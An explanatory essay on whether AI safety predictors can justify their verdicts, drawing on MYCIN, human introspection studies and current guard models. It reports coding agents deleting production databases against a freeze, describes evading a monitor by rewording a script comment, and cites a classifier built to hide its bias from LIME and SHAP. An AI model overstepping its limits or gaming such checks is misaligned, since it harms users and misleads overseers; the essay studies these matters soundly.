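# Can an AI system explain its verdicts as a human scientist would?

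## What are we asking when we ask an AI system why it reached a verdict?

Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who rely on them. It goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s. It is now also a safety matter, because companies let AI systems delete files and change live databases on their own. One proposed safeguard is a second AI system that examines each action before it happens and estimates the chance of harm. It is an open question whether such a system could also explain its estimates as a human scientist might explain a judgement, partly because "why?" can mean several different things.

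Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text, for routine maintenance. The agent proposes to run a script that deletes duplicate entries from the patient database. A safety predictor, which estimates whether a proposed action or answer will cause harm, reads the script and gives its verdict, a 66% probability that the hospital will lose patient records. The hospital tolerates a risk of 1%, so its guardrail, which combines the predictor with a rule that blocks whatever the predictor rates as too risky, stops the script. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail of this general kind whose predictor could return supporting statements along with its number. The hospital's predictor returns only the number, and the database administrator asks why it gave 66%.

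### Three meanings of "why"

She may want to know whether to believe the verdict. For that she needs a justification, meaning the evidence and argument that it is correct. For example, the justification might be that the script treats two entries as duplicates if the name and date of birth match, but in a large hospital some different patients will share both. The script deletes the older entry without merging the contents, and nobody has ever tried to restore the backup. A justification of 66% must also allow for the other 34%, and this one does because the backup may work. A database engineer who had never heard of the predictor could have written this argument, since it doesn't mention the predictor.

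Or she may suspect the predictor is faulty. Then she needs a causal explanation, an account of what in the input and the computation made the system give its verdict. Suppose the script's programmer left a comment at the top, "purge old entries", and the predictor has learned from its training examples to treat the word "purge" as a bad sign. The predictor takes the comment into account, even though the database ignores comments when it runs a script.

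Perhaps she just wants to get the clean-up done, and is asking what would have to be different for the script to pass. The answer to that is a counterfactual, a changed version of the case in which the verdict changes too. She could find some by editing the case and running the predictor again, with results such as these (the numbers, like the hospital, are invented):

| Version of the case | Verdict |
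|---|---|
| Original script, untested backup | 66% |
| Comment reworded, everything else the same | 12% |
| Comment kept, backup tested and working | 64% |

With these numbers, the engineer's argument is a good justification for stopping the script and a bad causal explanation of the 66%, because the backup hardly affected the predictor. "It reacted to the word 'purge'" is a good causal explanation and worthless as a justification. "Reword the comment" is a correct answer to the counterfactual question, and a dangerous one, since it brings the number down by 54 points and leaves the records exactly as exposed as before. (It still wouldn't get the script past a 1% limit, but a few more edits of the same sort might.)

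Counterfactuals can also mislead about causes. If the predictor reacted as strongly to a file name like "wipe_old" as to the comment, either might be enough to keep the verdict high. Rewording the comment alone would then change nothing, even though the comment helped raise the estimate. It also matters whether a counterfactual is about the world or about the verdict. A working backup would make the patients' records much safer, but it lowers the predictor's estimate by only two points.

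### Where the number comes from

The causal question is hard to answer, even though the predictor is a computer program and an engineer can inspect every step it takes, because the steps are arithmetic on lists of numbers. A neural network turns its input into such lists and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes on the output. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The network computes new activations for every input, using the same weights.

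The last layer of a language model produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A safety predictor built on a language model can take its verdict from the probability of "yes" after the question "Will this script destroy patient records?", or it can have the model write out an answer such as "66%".

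Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them over a huge number of examples so that the outputs get closer to the desired ones, so nobody wrote a rule about the word "purge". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. A network can also spread one concept over many of its units, as researchers already knew in the 1980s. An engineer who printed every activation behind the 66% would therefore have a very long list of unlabelled numbers, with no entry for "purge" or "backup".

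Researchers can still find some of what a network has learned. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers in 2014 saw that the early layers of an image network detected edges, and how others, examining language networks by hand, found single neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But people had to look for these features after training, which doesn't itself produce a readable list of reasons.

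Language models do produce text that looks like a list of reasons. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as working before its final answer. Since every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, this text can carry part of the computation. The rest happens in the activations, so a chain of thought could discuss the backup at length even if the word "purge" mostly determined the verdict. A self-explanation is the account a model gives of its own answer when asked. The model generates it token by token, with the verdict already in its input, and nothing in that procedure forces the account to match the computation that led to the verdict. "Stated reasons" covers both, and anything else that a system puts into words about why it reached a verdict.

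People already ask for such accounts after real accidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). According to The Stack, the agent explained that it had "panicked". In April 2026, another coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS and its backups in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and added that it had been trying to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials (Cape Argus, *AI Coding Agent Cursor Deletes PocketOS Database in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The list of rules concerns whether the deletion was wrong, which nobody doubted. The remark about credentials is a causal claim that may well be true. "Panicked" is what a person might say after such a mistake,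 so the word alone is weak evidence that anything like panic took place in the network.

### Faithful and plausible

Before 2020, researchers already had the terms "plausible" and "faithful" for explanations, but many did not keep the two apart. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations of language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call for a clear distinction. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will probably sound sensible, but they may have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A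 rationalisation is a plausible account built to fit an answer that the system reached in another way.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to conflate plausibility and faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, presumably worse than an obviously bad one, which the judge would at least distrust.

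They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't have needed it. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't establish faithfulness either. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

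Researchers can test an explanation against the model's behaviour. If an explanation identifies certain words as important, erasing them should change the output, while erasing the words it ranks lowest should not. In the hospital example, this means deleting "purge" and running the predictor again. These tests use counterfactuals as evidence about causes, so they have the weakness described above: when two words are each sufficient for the output, erasing only one does not reveal its role. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that erasure tests tend to rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which they decline to endorse.

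An explanation simplifies, so it always loses something, and they expect critics to find a counterexample to any method that claims perfect faithfulness. They therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still evaluates explanations by faithfulness and plausibility, and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goals.

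### MYCIN, and why a true record was not enough

Faithfulness was hardly a problem for MYCIN, an early system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and their treatment. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules that the team worked out with experts. A rule could include a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion.

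*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN goes up a level and shows the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The physician can also type HOW to see what supports an earlier conclusion.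 For the point about oxygen, MYCIN names Rule 027 and the certainty factors that rule supplied. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so", because the physician had entered that result.

These answers were faithful because they showed physicians the rules that had produced the advice. During each consultation, MYCIN kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried and why any of them failed. The explanation routine looked up the relevant rules in that record and translated them into English.

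William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, with a program called GUIDON. Clancey, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes how little the explanations could do for a student. His best-known example is a one-line rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason for it. It could truthfully report that it had ruled out the drug because of the rule, but it couldn't explain why anyone should follow it. A physician who knows the reason can weigh the damage to the teeth against a deadly infection that no other drug will treat, which someone who knows only the rule can't do.

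In MYCIN, WHY had a single meaning, roughly "how is this information useful?". Other readings of the question had no answer, or had one that nobody would want. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer could be that someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543. That explains what caused the order, but there was no medical reason for it.

Adding the missing reasons is harder than it sounds. Clancey points out that a justification has no natural stopping place: the steps behind the tetracycline rule soon lead into the chemistry of how the drug binds. Most people are satisfied with the explanation about teeth because they already know that nobody wants black teeth. A satisfying explanation can also be false. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose,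 an account that biologists have since discredited. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often couldn't, so human experts may not provide as simple a standard as one would hope.

William Swartout met the same problem at MIT with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could accurately report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 for a patient with high blood calcium, but it couldn't report that calcium and digitalis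 both make the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advice program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles, and recorded how it did so. When the program asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why", it could explain that low potassium and digitalis can each lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm, and that it therefore lowers the dose when potassium is low. This answer is a justification and, indirectly, a causal explanation, because XPLAIN had used those facts to build that step of the program. It is only as good as the medical facts that people put in. Clancey later became more sceptical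 about such justifications. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he describes them as design rationales, which record why people changed a model and what was wrong with the previous one, and no longer as objective proof that a rule is correct. He writes that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change.

Suppose the hospital had a MYCIN-style safety predictor. The administrator would type WHY and see the rule that a script that deletes entries in bulk without a tested backup gets a risk of 66%. She would know for certain what had produced the verdict, but not where the 66% came from or whether the rule makes sense for a script that removes only exact copies. With a neural network, she would have no such rule to question, and because no programmer chose the weights one by one, there would be no design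 notes explaining why they are reasonable.

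## How do human scientists justify a judgement, and do they know how they reached it?

A human expert can't list the rules behind a judgement either. Suppose a database engineer at the hospital glances at the clean-up script, feels uneasy, and takes another twenty minutes to work out what is wrong with it. She then writes down the argument about patients who share a name and a date of birth. Her colleagues can check that argument and act on it, but it doesn't record what went on in her head when she first glanced at the script, and she may not know that herself.

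### Finding an idea and justifying it

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, which is how someone came to have an idea, from the context of justification, which is the argument and evidence for it. Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, writers on science had separated the generation of new knowledge from its validation during the 19th century.

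Reichenbach thought that no theory of knowledge could be logically complete and also match how people actually think, since real thinking is vague and skips whole groups of steps. He wanted philosophers to study a "rational reconstruction" instead, a series of justifiable steps that leads from the same starting point to the same conclusion. His example is a mathematician, who may publish a new proof in a form quite unlike the way he found it. For Reichenbach, a reconstruction didn't have to follow the steps anyone had actually taken, but it did have to correspond to what the thinker meant. He noticed that people who see their thoughts set out like this often feel they understand them for the first time.

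A rational reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense can be orderly and still contain logical errors, because he treated describing a scientist's argument and criticising it as separate tasks (Aufrecht, 2018, *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*). The engineer's argument could fairly represent what she means and still fail, for example if another program merges the entries before the script runs.

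The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described making a discovery as he stepped onto an omnibus, at a time when he was travelling and had forgotten about his work. He realised that the transformations he had used to define a certain class of functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led up to the idea. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) quote this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, along with similar accounts by other mathematicians and writers. The way the idea came to Poincaré gives nobody a reason to believe it. Other mathematicians need a proof, which doesn't have to describe how he thought of it.

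In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because it misrepresents how scientists thought. He didn't mean that scientists misreport their facts. In a typical biology paper, the results section presents facts without saying what the author hoped to find, and the author then pretends, in the discussion, to wonder whether they mean anything. Medawar believed that every experiment starts from an expectation, which determines what the scientist looks at and which experiments seem worth doing. The expectation is a guess, and there is no logical method for producing good ones. Logic comes in afterwards, when the scientist deduces predictions from the guess and tests them. If the predictions fail, the scientist has to drop or change the hypothesis, and if they succeed, it "remains on probation". Medawar wanted papers to begin with the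 discussion, so that readers would meet the hypothesis before the facts.

Reichenbach and Medawar describe much the same gap between how scientists reach a conclusion and how they justify it in print. Whether the gap matters depends on what a publication implies about that process. A proof implies nothing about how its author found it, but a paper that presents a hypothesis as if it grew out of the data misleads readers about where the hypothesis came from. Likewise, an AI system's argument for its verdict misleads people about the system only if someone presents it as the reason the system gave that verdict.

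### What people say about their own choices

Medawar blamed convention and embarrassment for scientists' inaccurate accounts of how they reached their conclusions. Scientists who tried to give an accurate account might also fail, because people often don't know what influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so no difference in knit or sheerness could have explained a choice, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

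In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning pairs related to a target answer, such as Tide, raised that answer's average frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

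Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third reported that the hint had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, reported images of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had first shown some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of those participants said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

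Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people explain a response by judging which causes would be plausible, much as they would for somebody else, rather than by remembering how they reached it. If so, outsiders should give the same answers. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their judgement. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

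| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. The outsiders were just as accurate, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an observer could work out from a general description of the case. Researchers can apply the same test to a language model's reports on its own workings.

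Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their evidence. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In other studies, the factor the researchers varied may have been only one of several causes, so a person who named something else could have been right about the main one. The findings also may not apply to scientists, because most of the participants were students or passers-by making quick judgements, while a scientist may work on one question for months and keep notes.

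The stocking study also can't identify any one shopper whose choice depended on position. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Including swaps they mentioned in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%.

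In most of the other trials, people explained why they had preferred a face that they had in fact rejected. Some of these explanations can't have been about the original choice, such as those that cited dark hair when the woman originally chosen was blonde. Other people mentioned a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, so some trace of the real choice had survived. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. If people can give normal-sounding reasons for a choice they never made, then sounding normal is weak evidence that the reasons are the real ones. This doesn't mean that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

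Perhaps many of them noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue for this explanation in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a December 2025 article. Their first experiment used colour photographs on a computer screen, and the 41 participants had five seconds to look at the supposedly chosen picture before explaining their choice. They reported about 56% of the swaps at the time, and the total rises to 92% with those they correctly identified afterwards. Hindsight might account for some of the later identifications, but participants' pupils also widened more after a swap, whether or not they reported it. Ten people never spoke up during the task, and nine of them said later that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

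Petter Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original study confirmed the effect, and that participants weren't just afraid to say something odd was happening. Both teams may be right about their own participants, since people suspect a computer of an error more readily than they suspect someone who has just handed them a photograph. Eight of the ten silent participants in the newer study said they had given reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they weren't blind to their choice, but their explanations would still have misled anyone who believed them.

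### When people can report their thinking

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon accept that people make such errors but attribute them to the questions asked. They argue that people can reliably report information while they are attending to it, because it is then in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a puzzle puts this information into words as it comes up. Talking changes the thinking only if the instructions call for something the person wouldn't otherwise have attended to. When a researcher asks about reasons afterwards, the question is often about something the person never attended to, so the person has to infer an answer. The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to remember.

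Ericsson and Simon also check reports against other evidence. If a researcher asks whether someone broke a problem into smaller goals, a bare "yes" proves little, since a person could say it without remembering anything. But if the person immediately describes particular goals that are relevant to the problem and fit the other evidence about how they solved it, that is hard to explain unless they remember. Ericsson and Simon add that repeated thought processes tend to become automatic, which leaves fewer intermediate stages to report. An engineer who has read thousands of scripts may therefore be able to report less of her thinking than a beginner could. On this account, her colleagues would have learned something if she had thought aloud during the twenty minutes of checking, but her first glance may have left her with little to report except the feeling of unease.

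Better questions can help after the event too. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph trick with 30 students and changed the questioning after one of the three swaps. The interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes leading the student back to the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked questions like "What did you look at first?" and "What happened then?", but never "why", and returned to that moment whenever the student drifted into general explanations. With this interview, students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after ordinary questioning.

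The interviewer knew which photographs were the wrong ones and may have unintentionally given hints. Petitmengin and colleagues did this to match the original experiment, and they checked that the interviewer made no suggestions about the faces. A student can also detect a swap by remembering the face, without knowing what made it attractive. The result is therefore better evidence that careful questioning improves people's memory of a choice than that it reveals what caused it. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide.

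### Good judgement without words

Knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson quote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi: "we can know more than we can tell". People can do skilled work without being able to describe what they are doing, or make fine distinctions without knowing how to explain them. The physicians who couldn't justify their own rules to MYCIN's developers may have been relying on tacit knowledge.

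Others can still check how reliable such judgements are by counting how often they turn out to be right. If the engineer has objected to 100 scripts on instinct and 90 of them turned out to be harmful, her colleagues should take her unease seriously even before she can explain it. But the 90% applies equally to every script she dislikes, so it doesn't show them whether this one is an exception, and it may not hold for a new kind of script. Pressing her for reasons until she produced some wouldn't help either, since she might replace a good judgement she can't explain with a bad argument. She would do better to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her instinct.

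### What a scientist's justification gives other people

Colleagues who can't see into the engineer's head can still get a good deal from her argument. At its best, a scientist's justification gives other people the following:

- Evidence that they can check. Anyone who can read code can open the script and see that it compares only names and dates of birth.
- Steps that they can assess singly. The engineer might put the chance that the script deletes some patient's only entry at 94%, and the chance that the backup then fails at 70%. Multiplying these gives about 66%, and a colleague who accepts the 94% can still dispute the 70%.
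- Stated uncertainty and rival hypotheses. Perhaps the matching entries really do belong to the same people, whom the reception desk registered twice. Comparing addresses would help to decide between the two explanations.
- Answers to follow-up questions. If the administrator asks what a successful test of the backup would change, the engineer might reduce the 70% to 5%. The total would then be just under 5%, still well above the hospital's limit of 1%.
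- Predictions that could fail. If the engineer is right, running the script on a copy of the database will leave some patients with no entry at all. If every patient is still there, she was wrong.

Colleagues can also use follow-up questions to check whether an argument supports the estimate given with it. The hospital's safety predictor lowered its estimate by only two points when the backup worked. If the engineer's argument relied on the backup being untested, and she refused to change her estimate after a successful test, her colleagues would be right to ask what else it was based on. Her confidence would not count as a reason. Medawar wrote in a later book that how strongly a scientist believes a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true.

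### Does an accurate account of one's own thinking belong on the list?

There is a good case for leaving it off. Aufrecht quotes a version of Reichenbach's distinction between two questions about any claim: "How did someone come to accept that p?" and "Is p justified?" On the traditional position, as the philosopher Jarrett Leplin describes it, all that matters is the approval an idea deserves, whether or not anyone has given it. On this view, a true account of the engineer's first glance would add nothing to the script, the arithmetic and the test on a copy, which her colleagues already have. The clearest example is in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof is correct however its author found it.

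Aufrecht reports that some philosophers rejected the distinction altogether after the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because it let people judge the content of a scientific argument while ignoring how it developed. Schickore, in *Genres of justification*, found no agreement even in the twenty-first century on whether the distinction is indispensable, irrelevant or harmful.

How a scientist reached a result can change how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose a scientist runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that mentions only the successful test makes a likely accident look like a discovery. Someone who separates how a result was reached from how it is justified can reply that the other 19 tests are evidence too, so they belong in the justification,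 and a laboratory notebook records them without any introspection. That seems right about these tests, and it means that scientists should give readers an accurate record of what they did, even if they can't accurately report their thinking.

The notebook doesn't cover everything, though. The engineer's 70% estimate that the backup failed is a judgement, and her colleagues have to rely on her for it until someone tests the backup. If the estimate comes from having watched similar backups fail, they have some reason to accept it. If it comes from a dislike of the company that sold the backup system, they have much less reason, and she may be no better than they are at telling where it came from.

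## What reasons do safety systems give today, and why ask for more?

The engineer can at least try to explain where her 70% came from. Many of the safety predictors companies run today return only a score or a label. Others write a paragraph of reasons, but it takes some work to find out how reliable those reasons are.

### Scores and labels

To build an ordinary safety classifier, a company collects thousands of examples, labels each one as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the hospital's predictor is of this kind, the only honest answer to "why 66%?" is that the script resembles scripts that people labelled harmful. The predictor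 can't report what the scripts have in common, which might be the word "purge".

Some classifiers add a category to their verdict. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released in 2023, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it writes a code for the type of harm. The administrator might learn that her script counts as a data-loss problem rather than a privacy problem. She would then know where to look, but would still have no reason to believe the classification.

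Companies keep using these systems because they are fast, cheap and often more accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own model that reasons from a policy. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to decide which content the slower model should examine. Content that the small classifiers let through gets no written reasons, including any dangerous content they miss.

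### Guards that read a policy

The slower kind of guard is a language model that receives a written policy along with the content to be judged. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A developer can write any policy, and the model produces a chain of thought followed by a decision. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for adapting safety checks to new policies without retraining, describes these two outputs as separate channels, one for the "thought" and one for the final answer.

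Suppose the hospital's policy forbids scripts that delete records in bulk unless someone has successfully restored the backup. A guard of this kind could write that the script deletes in bulk, that the maintenance log shows no test of the backup, and that the script therefore breaks the rule. The administrator can check each statement, which gives her a better justification than 66% alone. But the verdict covers only whether the script violates the policy, not how likely the hospital is to lose records. Like MYCIN, the guard also applies the rule without justifying it.

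MYCIN's explanations at least quoted the rule correctly. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI cautions that the model's chain of thought can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't match the policy it was asked to apply. OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought directly so that developers could see how the model reasons. Although the administrator can catch a misquoted rule by reading the policy, she can't tell from the text whether the misquotation affected the verdict.

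The verdicts themselves are far from perfect. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for a stronger system that OpenAI uses internally. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

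By June 2026, policy-reading guards were common enough that researchers published a benchmark for them, *SafePyramid* (2026). One of the guards in it, DynaGuard, answers PASS or FAIL. Reasons are optional, since its standard prompt asks for a few sentences of reasoning about each rule before the decision only if a certain tag is present.

### Reasons before the verdict, and after it

A language model produces its text in order, so reasons it writes after a verdict can't have influenced that verdict. Google's ShieldGemma (2024), for example, is prompted to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then go through the question step by step. Its score comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token, so it is fixed before the model writes any reasons.

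Reasons that come first can influence the verdict, but the word "purge" could still decide it while the guard writes about the backup.

The way developers train these guards does little to rule this out. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, wanted a guard that gives reasons, but existing datasets contained only human-assigned labels. So they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each example with its correct label and had it write the intermediate steps. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps of reasoning. *GSPR* (2025) similarly uses a prompt that tells the model to "explain why the safety label is", followed by the correct label. In both cases the training text is a rationalisation, though it may often be a good argument for the answer.

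GuardReasoner then learns to write such an account first and its verdict second. In training, it maximises the probability of the reasoning R and the label Y together, given the case X. That probability splits into two factors:

P(R, Y | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | R, X)

The first factor rewards the model for writing what GPT-4o would have written. The second rewards it for giving the right label when given both the case and the reasoning, but does not require the label to depend on the reasoning. In a further stage, Liu and colleagues have the model answer each case several times, select the cases it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and train it to prefer an output with the right label. This also reinforces the reasoning in that output, whether or not the reasoning is good.

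Writing reasons first can still change verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested two general models with and without a chain of thought and compared their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model and task | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful prompts | 70.0 | 78.0 |
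| GPT-4o, harmful responses | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4, harmful prompts | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4, harmful responses | 71.8 | 72.4 |

GPT-4o clearly gave different verdicts when it reasoned first, so the text probably affected them. Reasoning first made almost no difference to GPT-4's score. The GPT-4o result is an average over thousands of cases, so it doesn't show that the reasons given in any one case were the real ones. Extra text might also help simply by giving the model more steps of computation.

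A more direct test would keep the script the same and edit the reasons. Someone could replace "nobody has tested the backup" with "the backup works" in the guard's chain of thought, let it continue, and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have run experiments like this on general language models, with mixed results. The published scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and GuardReasoner compare only labels, so a guard could earn the same scores even if its reasons had nothing to do with its verdicts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, already encourages companies to rely on these reasons by covering how to build them into their moderation systems.

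### Explaining a score from outside

When a classifier returns only a number, or gives reasons nobody trusts, an engineer can ignore its internals and study how its output changes with the input. The two best-known methods for this are LIME and SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). For the hospital's script, LIME would make many copies with random words deleted and run the predictor on each. It would then fit a simple formula that adds up a weight for every word still present, matching most closely on the copies that resemble the original. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. The formula is only meant to describe the predictor's behaviour on texts similar to this script.

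Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen in training, and anyone who looked only at that figure would have trusted it. But LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers and has nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word happened to be about atheism.

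SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. It deals better with inputs that can stand in for each other. Suppose the clean-up script has the comment "purge old entries" and is also called "wipe_old", with these invented results:

| What the predictor sees | Verdict |
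|---|---|
| Neither the comment nor the file name | 12% |
| The comment only | 66% |
| The file name only | 64% |
| Both | 70% |

Erasing only the comment lowers the verdict by 6 points, and erasing only the file name lowers it by 4. SHAP instead averages each one's effect over every order in which the two could be added. The comment adds 54 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 30. The file name adds 52 or 4, an average of 28. The two averages add up to 58 points, the whole difference between 12% and 70%.

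Two features give four combinations to run, but 200 words give 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so in practice SHAP estimates the averages from a sample. Both methods also have to run the model on strange inputs, such as a script with half its words missing, and what a model does with those may be a poor guide to what it does with real scripts. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that decided by race on real records and by a harmless feature when it detected the artificial ones the methods generate. The explanations then pointed to the harmless feature.

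An attribution is a partial causal explanation. The administrator would learn from the 30 points for the comment that the predictor is faulty, but not whether her patients' records are in danger.

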